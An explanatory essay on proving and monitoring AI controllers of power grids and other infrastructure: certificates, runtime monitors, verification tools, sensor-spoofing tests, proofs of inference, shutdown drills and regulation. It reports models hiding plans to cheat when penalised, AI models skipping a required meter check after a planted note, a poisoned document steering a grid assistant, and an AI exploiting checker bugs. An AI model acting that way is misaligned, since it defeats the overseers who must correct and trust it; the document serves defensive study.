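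It can be hard to find a property that no step destroys. Take a train approaching another train that has stopped on the line. "The trains haven't collided" is true when they are 100 metres apart, but at 40 metres a second it won't be true for long. A better property compares the remaining distance with the distance the train needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

barrier = stopping distance − remaining distance

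A barrier certificate is a function used to prove that a controller keeps a system out of disaster. The function is zero or less wherever the system may start and positive in every disaster, and the controller never lets it rise above zero. For a train approaching a stopped train, one such function is the stopping distance minus the distance to the other train. At 40 metres a second, with brakes that slow the train by 1 metre a second every second, the stopping distance is 800 metres. If the controller starts braking at least 800 metres away, the function stays at zero or less and the train never hits the other one.

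Engineers use a barrier certificate to show that a system stays out of danger, and a Lyapunov certificate to show that it settles down after a disturbance. A Lyapunov certificate is a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In the voltage example, *x*² works. Without disturbances, it falls to 64 percent of its value every minute, so the gap shrinks towards zero. With disturbances of up to 0.1, it is certain to fall only while the gap is larger than 0.5, so the certificate shows that larger gaps shrink towards 0.5, but not that they disappear.

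Nobody could guess such a function for a grid with thousands of generators. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes training a neural network to find one. A separate program then checks the function. As with a sudoku, checking the answer is much easier than finding it, so the network doesn't have to be trustworthy.

### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

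Engineers can often avoid proving anything about the most complicated part of a system. The main controller, which might be a large neural network, drives the train as efficiently as it can. A runtime monitor checks the barrier before each action. If the action could make the barrier positive, the monitor switches control to a backup, which in this case only has to apply the brakes.

In the proof, engineers have to assume that the main controller takes the worst possible action between checks. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and the train can gain half a metre a second in that time. A train travelling at 40 metres a second could then cover about 40 metres before the next check and need another 820 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene once less than about 860 metres remain. The engineers can prove this without knowing how the main controller chooses its actions.

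The engineers do have to know that the brakes work. If wet leaves halve the braking rate, the train needs 1,600 metres to stop, and the proof no longer guarantees the passengers' safety. The engineers could assume slippery rails all year, but then trains would have to run further apart and the line would carry fewer of them. The main controller must also be unable to bypass the monitor because, as Kang and Kim point out, a monitor can block only what passes through it.

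A train has an obvious safe state, standing still, but other systems may not. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so the backup has to stop the car first. Malik's work on shielded controllers showed that even doing nothing can be dangerous on a grid where a line has just failed. With this design, engineers can avoid having to prove a neural network safe only if they can prove that the backup is safe from every state in which it might take over.

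### What engineers have proved so far

The most impressive results concern ordinary software. seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with each other. Its developers proved that its code does exactly what its specification requires. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the code has about 10,000 lines and the proof about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more, plus nine for developing better tools.

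HACMS was a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. At the start, professional hackers seized control of a small drone in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of its software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without the right credentials. The hackers had six weeks and the full source code but couldn't break in.

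In the second phase the researchers added seL4 and gave the hackers a head start by letting them run any code they liked in the part of the drone's computer that ran the camera software. The hackers destroyed that software during a flight, but the drone flew on normally. They also failed to disrupt a Boeing helicopter big enough to carry two people, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. Later the researchers added a monitor that overrode any other software that tried to take the helicopter outside a set area.

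This evidence comes from real machines, but three insiders wrote the account. Two worked for DARPA, and the third, Fisher, had earlier started the project there. The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers couldn't touch it, and they couldn't stop anyone from jamming the radio. They proved that hackers couldn't use certain methods to take control, but not that the helicopter would always fly sensibly.

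Proof also takes a lot of work. At seL4's rate, verifying a program of a million lines would take 1,100 person-years, although some other projects needed much less effort per line. AI could reduce this work. Kang and Kim recount that in October 2026, OpenAI published over 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

The checker might be wrong, though. Many of those proofs rely on Lean, a program for checking mathematics, and Kang and Kim describe errors in its core that AI testing uncovered. An OpenAI agent used one of them to find two ways to make Lean accept a false statement. Lean's developers fixed the errors, but an AI system trying to get its own controller approved would have a reason to look for others. A second, independent checker would give further protection.

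CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and its developer proved that its translations are correct. When researchers tested many compilers with random programs, they found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues report that these were in a part the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. The testers spent six years of computer time looking for a wrong translation by the proven part and didn't find one.

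### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, so people can prove things about its output even though it has no lines of code for an engineer to reason about. The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers tried replacing a huge table of advice with a set of small neural networks, each of which takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

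Each of the networks has 300 units that can be on or off, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Verification tools instead calculate the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose an input *a* lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes *a*, another computes 1 − *a*, and the output is their sum. Each unit can reach 1, so the tool calculates an upper bound of 2 for the output, although the output is always exactly 1. That bound is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, so the tool splits the input range in half. When *a* is at most 0.5, the first unit can't exceed 0.5 and the second can't exceed 1, so the output is at most 1.5. The same bound holds for the other half, which completes the proof.

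Splitting the input ranges works well with five inputs, since dividing each range into ten gives 100,000 boxes to check. With 400 inputs, the same division would give 10⁴⁰⁰ boxes, so tools have to be much more selective about what they split.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest between such tools. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The problems included these:

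| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability controller | 275 | 6 | The drone settles down after a disturbance |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right in a given kind of encounter |
| Power-flow predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | The predicted settings don't break the grid's limits by much |
| Small image transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
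| Large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to some or all pixels don't change the label |

Contestants attempted networks of these sizes but did not necessarily verify them. The largest network is a misleading guide to what the tools can do, because the test changed only one pixel of one picture, a very small part of what a camera might see. Transformers are the design behind large language models, but the competing team that proposed this problem limited its versions to two or three layers to keep the task manageable. Leading language models are vastly bigger, and nobody has defined a good answer exactly enough for a tool to check.

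The power-flow problem is the closest to running a vital system. The network predicts how to run the generators for a given pattern of demand, and the tools check line loads, voltages and generator limits. They check only small changes around a pattern that already has a workable solution. An operator would want a guarantee that also covers new patterns of demand and the failure of a power station.

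### What happened to the British programme

The largest public attempt to apply these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started in 2024 at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes the original aim as developing a way to build AI agents or advisory tools that manage physical systems with quantitative guarantees, more efficiently and robustly than existing operations. If it had succeeded, a grid operator could have received an AI controller with its own safety certificate.

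ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant to develop the machine-learning side, with applications due by 1 October 2025. By 28 November it had changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to leading AI models improving faster than expected, which meant specialised systems were no longer the best investment. The £18 million went towards better proof tools that any AI model could use.

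ARIA also dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. One of the programme's original hopes was that a few successes would persuade countries to allow powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its output for safety. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

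The agency changed its plans before anyone had built and tested such a controller, so the change doesn't show that the original idea was technically wrong. Security is a sensible place to start, since software is easier to describe exactly than a power grid, and hackers are already using AI. But the programme's main demonstrations will now be about software, so a certified AI grid controller is probably further off. The field is also small. Fisher, who started HACMS, now runs ARIA, so the two best-known cases for proof come from people who work together.

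### Whether mathematics rules it out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this result to a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. One example is a program that checks the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. Mathematicians have long believed that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can certify that the safe will stay shut, even if it is still shut after a million steps.

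He proves that a gatekeeper that demands machine-checkable evidence must either turn away some safe programs or let in some unsafe ones.

Engineers can usually accept a check that turns away some safe programs. Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs correctly, but as Kang and Kim stress, it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. The voltage controller has such a proof. A gatekeeper for a grid could refuse any program without a proof, and the programmers would have to write something simpler. Pérez-Acle himself shows that a gatekeeper can keep a useful list of approved programs. In his simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical".

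The amount of computing required is a more practical obstacle. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle every state they might reach could be checked, but even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the visible universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) separates questions that no procedure can answer from questions that would take an impossible amount of work, though the difference matters little to someone buying a controller.

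Both obstacles are good reasons to design systems so that people can check them. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code, because programmers who know they'll need a proof can choose designs that make it easier. Another option, which *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also favours, is to check each decision instead of the system that makes it. An operator may never be able to prove that a planning network always produces safe plans, but it is much easier to check this hour's plan against a list of power-line limits.

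### People in the model

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people, the world economy and delicate ecosystems may be too complicated for anyone to model accurately by hand. An AI could learn a model from data, but the model might make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. A very accurate model of human behaviour would also be a powerful AI itself.

One proposal is that the model should allow for everything people might do, within limits, instead of trying to predict what they will do. The verifier would then have to prove that the system is safe in every case. Suppose a shop has three days of stock and receives one day's worth of food every day. If customers never buy more than 1.2 days' worth in a day, the shop can't run out for at least 15 days. If they might buy four days' worth, it could be empty by the first evening. The limit has to be high enough to cover panic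 buying, but if it is too high, the system can't be proved safe.

The shop can avoid this problem by rationing. If it never sells more in a day than it receives, its stock can't fall, whatever customers try to do. Rationing is the equivalent of the train's brakes. It works because the rule limits the shop, which the owner controls, rather than the customers.

An economy has few rules of this kind, and people adapt to whoever is steering it, so they could respond in many different ways. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them visible. That is a fair reason to write the model down. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans dangerously well, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a model might exist only inside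 the AI, where nobody could audit it, and because a network could do great damage without understanding the world at all.

### Who writes the specification

The proof that the shop's stock never falls would also hold for a shop that sold nothing. Someone has to add the requirement that customers be able to eat, then decide how much food each should get, which customers come first, and what to do when there isn't enough.

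Dalrymple and colleagues say that the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from "collective deliberation". Ammann treats how to organise this as an open research problem, including how groups can bargain when their preferences are only partly known. A verifier can't help with that, just as a climate controller can't decide which country's preferred temperature to aim for.

Unlike the weights of a neural network, a formal specification is something voters and regulators can debate in public. They can argue, for example, about whether any district should ever lose power for more than two hours. Countries that distrust each other could also check the same proof for themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which were possible only because each side could verify what the other was doing.

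They also want specifications that a system can fully satisfy. A controller told to keep every home above 16°C can reach that goal and stop, whereas one told to make heating as cheap as possible will keep looking for savings, perhaps in ways the designers forgot to forbid. It should be easier for people to agree on a short list of limits than on a complete account of what they want, but the limits protect only what someone thought to include.

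### How far proof could reach in each sector

Proof can reach furthest where the behaviour of the system follows known physical laws, instruments can measure the limits, and a backup has somewhere safe to go. That puts energy first and the economy last:

| Sector | What engineers could prove | What they would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Energy | A controller's orders keep line loads, voltages and frequency within limits | The model includes every device that matters, such as relays and rooftop solar |
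| 2. Food | Freezer and warehouse software follows its rules, and stocks last for a given range of demand | How shoppers, farmers and drivers behave, and how bad a harvest can be |
| 3. Climate | The yearly calculation is correct and injections stay below an agreed maximum | How the real climate responds |
| 4. Economy | Payment software never creates or loses money | How people respond to the controller itself |

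Ammann makes a similar distinction. She lists energy, transport and supply chains among the areas where engineers might certify a controller or an advisory tool. For climate and macroeconomic models, she says the goal is "not certified autonomy", and that it may make more sense to check whether a model is consistent than whether it is correct.

Energy's lead is smaller than it looks. In the Iberian blackout, relays omitted from the standard checks disconnected one plant after another, and a proof based on those checks would have omitted them too. But engineers can add relays to a model once they know about them. Many parts of the food supply are as easy to verify as a drone's software, but the people who connect those parts are harder to verify. Britain's programme has made a start with medicines, where ARIA reports that one team interviewed more than 80 supply-chain professionals and built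 mathematical models of how the work is done.

A climate controller's software would be the easiest to verify, since it does one short calculation a year. Almost all the risk is in how the climate responds, and the obvious backup, stopping the aerosol injections, is dangerous once they are masking a lot of warming. Climate control would still be easier to verify than economic control, because publishing a forecast doesn't change how the atmosphere behaves.

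Some properties of an economic system are simple to prove. If every transfer takes from one account exactly what it adds to another, the total in all the accounts never changes. A bank could prove this about its software today, but the proof would still hold however badly the network in charge spent the money.

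## Checking and stopping a network while it runs

Engineers finish a proof before a network starts work, so the proof can't cover a sensor that somebody tampers with a year later, or a model that the operator quietly swaps for a cheaper one. Inspectors would have to follow decisions while the network runs. They would need to know whether the readings were true, which model used them, why it issued a given command, and whether anyone could still stop the equipment from carrying it out.

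### Two checkers with the same evidence

In many designs for AI on power grids, an agent proposes an action and a separate program, called a gate, simulates it before approving it. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested what happens when the agent and the gate rely on the same false readings.

The test used a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Too much solar power raises the voltage, so the operator holds some of it back, and groups of installations send requests to release more. A request is unsafe if it would raise the voltage at any point more than 5 percent above normal. Xia generated 1,654 requests, all close to that limit.

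An ordinary gate estimates the voltages across the grid from the available readings, and rejects a request if the simulated voltage is too high or the readings are inconsistent. With genuine readings, it approved 3 percent of unsafe requests. Xia then simulated an attacker who could falsify the solar installations' reports. In a typical attack, no reported voltage changed by more than about half a percent, yet the gate approved 95 percent of unsafe requests.

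Xia's alternative reads four smart meters that the attacker doesn't control and repeats the safety calculation with them:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

For example, the true voltage might be 104 percent of normal while false reports put it at 102.5. If a request would add 2 points, the ordinary gate predicts 104.5 and approves it, but the meter check gives 106 and rejects it. The new gate also releases part of the power as a trial and compares the effect with the prediction, which helps when the operator's own records are wrong.

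| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with honest readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95 percent | 3 percent |
| Ordinary gate with a 1 percent safety margin | 22 percent | 100 percent |
| Asking the solar installations for new readings | 94 percent | 3 percent |
| Checking that the meters roughly agree with the estimate | 58 percent | 4 percent |
| Repeating the calculation with the meters, plus a trial | 3 percent | 22 percent |

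How the gate used the meters also mattered. When Xia added the same four readings to the ordinary estimate, they corrected only about a sixth of the error, because the false reports still influenced the estimate. With both methods tuned to reject a similar share of safe requests, adding the meters to the estimate let through 32 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 percent for repeating the calculation.

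Attackers who knew the new gate's design initially got 87 percent of unsafe requests past it, because the gate still used the installations' own reports to predict how much the voltage would rise. When Xia changed it to use limits set by the operator, the figure fell to 20 percent. All of a checker's inputs therefore have to be independent of the systems it checks, including those that seem minor. Honest mistakes can also let unsafe requests through. When the records listed an installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the new gate approved 12 percent of unsafe requests, partly because the meters' labels came from the same records.

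Xia also had three Claude models decide on requests, with the meters available as a tool. They usually checked the meters without being told to, and false readings alone never led them to break the limit in 174 unsafe cases. But when the data included a note that verification wasn't required, two of the models approved three unsafe requests between them. A gate that the models couldn't skip blocked all three. These results come from one simulated grid. Reading a meter on demand takes minutes, so the method suits control-room decisions but not a governor's split-second response.

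AI agents can also produce misleading data themselves. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a chain of three agents that forecast demand, estimate voltages and issue orders, with a checker comparing their messages against measurements and physics. In one case, a mistake in units or scale raised the voltage to 6.7 percent above normal without the checker and 4.3 percent with it. Simpler checkers did nearly as well. Most messages that were out of date but consistent went undetected, because a set of readings from an hour earlier still obeys the laws of physics. Inspectors would therefore need a trustworthy record of when each measurement was made.

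### Which model is running

Inspectors who trust the inputs still need to know that the operator is running the model they approved. The easiest evidence to produce is a log in which each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry would change every fingerprint from then on, so an inspector who had kept yesterday's last fingerprint would notice. But the operator could still write a false entry in the first place. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes this objection to signed receipts, which come from the party that inspectors suspect.

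In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. This is fast, but inspectors have to trust the manufacturer's keys and tamper protection. Song adds that the method ties the check to particular chips and doesn't cover some of the AI chips that Google and Amazon design.

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on trusting a chip. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Language models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices. To check a claim that *A* × *B* = *C*, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed picking a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and testing whether

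*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

If *C* is wrong, each test catches it at least half the time, so the chance that 30 tests all miss it is less than one in a billion. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion steps, and 30 tests take about 1.5 billion. Modern proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then proves that a model with those weights produced a given answer. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

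Producing these proofs is expensive. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, warn that published costs aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security and precision. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a new system and compares it with FlashProve, from Anthropic, which handles the largest model of the three here:

| System | Largest model | Proving time on one graphics processor | Hides the weights |
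|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes. FlashProve normally proves only the token that follows each block of text, while Sable proves a whole reply. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to produce it. According to Song, FlashProve's proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial setup takes to process the text.

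A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. If a network made one decision of that length every five minutes, the proofs would cost about $6,700 a year. At one decision a second, they would cost about $2 million a year, and 93 processors would have to work in parallel to keep up. An operator could therefore wait for a proof before dispatching power stations, but not before stopping a fall in grid frequency.

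Sable's proofs cover a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI chips round their results in ways that vary. In a test on Wikipedia text, the modified model's preferred next token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. An operator would have to run the modified version and test it separately. Solberg calculates that roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

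Checking a sample of the work is cheaper. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. Song's system records the model's ordinary calculations and later checks randomly chosen pieces. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and inspectors check *k* pieces, then:

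chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − σ)*ᵏ*

Inspectors who check 20 pieces of work will almost certainly catch an operator who cheated on half of it. If only 1 percent of the work is wrong, they need to check 459 pieces for a 99 percent chance of finding an error. Song's default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the work. They would catch a company that used a cheaper model throughout, but could miss a single altered switching order.

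Inspectors could also rerun the same inputs on their own machines. Rounding differences have made this difficult for large models, but MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce these differences exactly.

None of these methods shows that a decision was good. In Xia's experiment, the fooled gate could have supplied a perfect proof that it had run the approved software. The proof also has to cover the order that the equipment receives. Otherwise, an operator could supply a proof for one order and send another. In one of Xia's tests, the gate issued a token for the exact settings it had checked, and the grid carried out only orders with a matching token.

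### Reasons that someone can check

Written reasons can help inspectors find out why an AI agent chose an action. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face learned much of what they know about the agents' motives by reading the agents' written reasoning. But a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with why it made a choice. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating.

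It is safer to ask for reasons that contain a testable prediction. In Bahi and Masrur's simulation, the agent that issues orders must also state the highest voltage it expects and how much power it will hold back. The checker calculates both from the order and flags a mismatch. An operator could require similar predictions from a food network, such as how many days of stock each town will have after a planned delivery. People can test these predictions without trusting the model, although the predictions don't reveal what it was really doing.

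### Why people can't approve everything

A person could read reasons like these for an important decision, but not for every action. Spending one minute on each of the 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face would take 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

Adding reviewers would help less than it seems. If a network makes 2,000 requests a day and one of them is harmful, a person reviewing them all in eight hours has about 14 seconds for each. A reviewer who wrongly suspects 1 percent of the harmless requests will raise about 20 false alarms for every harmful request. After a month, the reviewer will have learned that nearly all their suspicions are wrong.

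Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that exploits this. The attacker alters a document that a grid operator's AI assistant uses, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like standard procedure. A tired operator with many alerts and little time accepts it, and the log shows that a person approved the action.

People could instead approve the limits in advance, decide case by case on the few actions that are hard to undo, and check a random sample of the rest. Checking 300 decisions gives about a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one in 100 of them. But a sample would probably miss a single disastrous order, so the network also needs limits on how much damage it can do before anyone notices.

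### Limits on size and speed

Thapa and colleagues list the delay between detecting a failure and containing it among five things that operators should measure. This delay can set a speed limit:

fastest allowed change = largest tolerable change ÷ (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

If a grid can absorb a mistake of 1,000 MW and people need 20 minutes to notice and stop it, the network should change supply by no more than 50 MW a minute. Large wind and solar plants cut their output more than 12 times as fast just before the Iberian blackout.

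The speed limit has to cover the whole network, because one hundred agents that could each move 50 MW a minute could together move 5,000 MW a minute. Engineers would also have to exempt simple protective devices that must act within seconds, such as governors, and test those exemptions separately. The limit may also delay a large change that the grid urgently needs.

### A shutdown that people have practised

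The speed limit calculation assumes that people can stop the network in the expected time. On a grid, the separate stop that DeBardeleben calls for could cancel the network's credentials at each substation, so the equipment would reject its commands and return to fixed rules. Operators would also have to cancel any authority the network had passed to other agents.

Only a drill would show how long this takes. If people needed 40 minutes instead of 20, the speed limit in the example would have to fall from 50 to 25 MW a minute. Some drills should take away the staff's usual tools, since AWS's engineers had to repair their own tools before they could fully end the 2025 outage. DeBardeleben also proposes testing whether people can reverse a wrongly approved change, including under stress.

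For a food supply, the drill should continue after the network is shut down and also test the manual fallback, which is the hardest part.

### A ladder of authority

An operator could increase a network's authority one step at a time, with stronger evidence for each step. The ladder below combines DeBardeleben's controls with the usual levels of authority:

| Step | What the network may do | Evidence needed for the next step |
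|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Make decisions that nobody carries out | A full year of sensible decisions, including when readings are missing or false |
| Advise | Show its recommendations to operators | Operators use the good advice and reject bad advice that testers have planted |
| Act after approval | Carry out actions that a person has approved | Independent readings expose simulated attacks, and staff can reverse mistakes |
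| Act unless vetoed | Act after a delay long enough for a person to object | Staff notice and veto planted errors before the delay ends |
| Act alone | Act within fixed limits on size and speed | A long record at this level, before anyone widens the limits |

A network might reach the last step for one bank of reactors while still only advising on whether to cut power to a city. It should never reach that step for some powers, such as control of a large climate intervention.

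The ladder also needs a rule for moving a network down. A network could drop one level whenever it broke a limit, lost its independent readings or failed a drill, and it should also drop one after a major update. Smaller errors need a statistical rule. If the operator claimed one bad order in 1,000 and inspectors found three in the first 500, the claim would probably be false. If the true rate were one in 1,000, they would find three or more in 500 orders only about 1.4 percent of the time.

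This rule should take effect without a vote by the company, which would have a financial reason to explain away each failure. The company would also need enough trained people to work at the level below. It couldn't go back to having people approve orders after a network mistake if it had dismissed everyone who used to do this.

### Writing a safety case

Before the network is given more autonomy, the operator could present a safety case. It might start with the claim that the network can switch one bank of reactors on its own while keeping the voltage within its safe range. This would rest on smaller claims that the readings are accurate, the approved model is running, the limits work, and staff can stop the network in time. Test results, proofs and drill records would support these smaller claims.

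Inspectors can use this structure to find the weakest part of the argument. If the argument depends on four independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, there is only an 81 percent chance that all four are true. Strengthening the least certain claim is usually better than adding evidence for one that nobody doubts.

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But a company can write one just to confirm what it already believes. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An outside reviewer should therefore have the time and information to try to prove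 a safety case wrong.

### What law and guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring such controls. It classes AI systems as high-risk when they are safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must manage the risks, build in automatic logging, and let people override or stop the system. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

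The category doesn't include the food supply, and a program that runs part of a grid without being a safety component may fall outside it. Under the 2024 text, developers of AI for infrastructure can check their own compliance, with no independent inspector.

In December 2025, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint, non-binding principles for using AI with industrial control equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people in oversight roles and design systems to fail safely. Thapa and colleagues find that existing frameworks give operators little help with old equipment, models that a supplier controls, and urgent decisions.

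State laws in the United States mainly cover companies that develop the most powerful models. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. If a utility gave a model control of its grid, the utility's regulator would need to set separate rules.

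### Inspecting a network that crosses borders

Spain's grid might one day run on an American model in an Irish data centre. Spain's regulator could demand records from a Spanish power company but would have much less authority over the model's developer. The developer might refuse to show any government the model's weights, while governments might keep details of their infrastructure secret.

Zero-knowledge proofs could let inspectors check the model without seeing its weights. MIRI proposes a method with a similar purpose for countries that don't trust each other. Verifiers would re-run inputs on their own machines to check what each country runs on monitored chips. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) also discussed hardware attestation and physical sensors as ways to verify AI without unrestricted access. Governments would still have to agree on who does the checking and what happens when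 a check fails.

The obvious precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, count the uranium and plutonium, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which showed the limits of inspecting only what a country declares. The agency later gained wider access in countries that agreed to it. Inspectors of a planetary network would likewise need to look for undeclared data centres and connections.

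However, the IAEA's inspectors have an advantage because nuclear material is scarce and hard to make. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. Anyone with access to a model's weights, by contrast, can copy them within hours and change them afterwards. Chips and large data centres are easier to count, but counting them doesn't show what software they run. IAEA inspections also look for weapons work, while each country remains responsible for the safety of its own reactors. Nuclear inspection therefore offers no model of an international body that decides whether a running system is safe enough.

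In civil aviation, countries generally accept each other's safety certificates, and a United Nations agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines. But this trust can fail. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, China and many other countries grounded the model before the United States, which had certified it.

They could do this because each country controlled its own airspace. Countries that share a power network could keep similar control if they set their own limits on equipment in their territory and practised how to disconnect. In the Iberian blackout, the relays that cut the lines to France protected the rest of Europe. Countries would have no such protection from a climate network, because only the governments that controlled the aircraft could change what the network did, although any government could check its yearly calculation.
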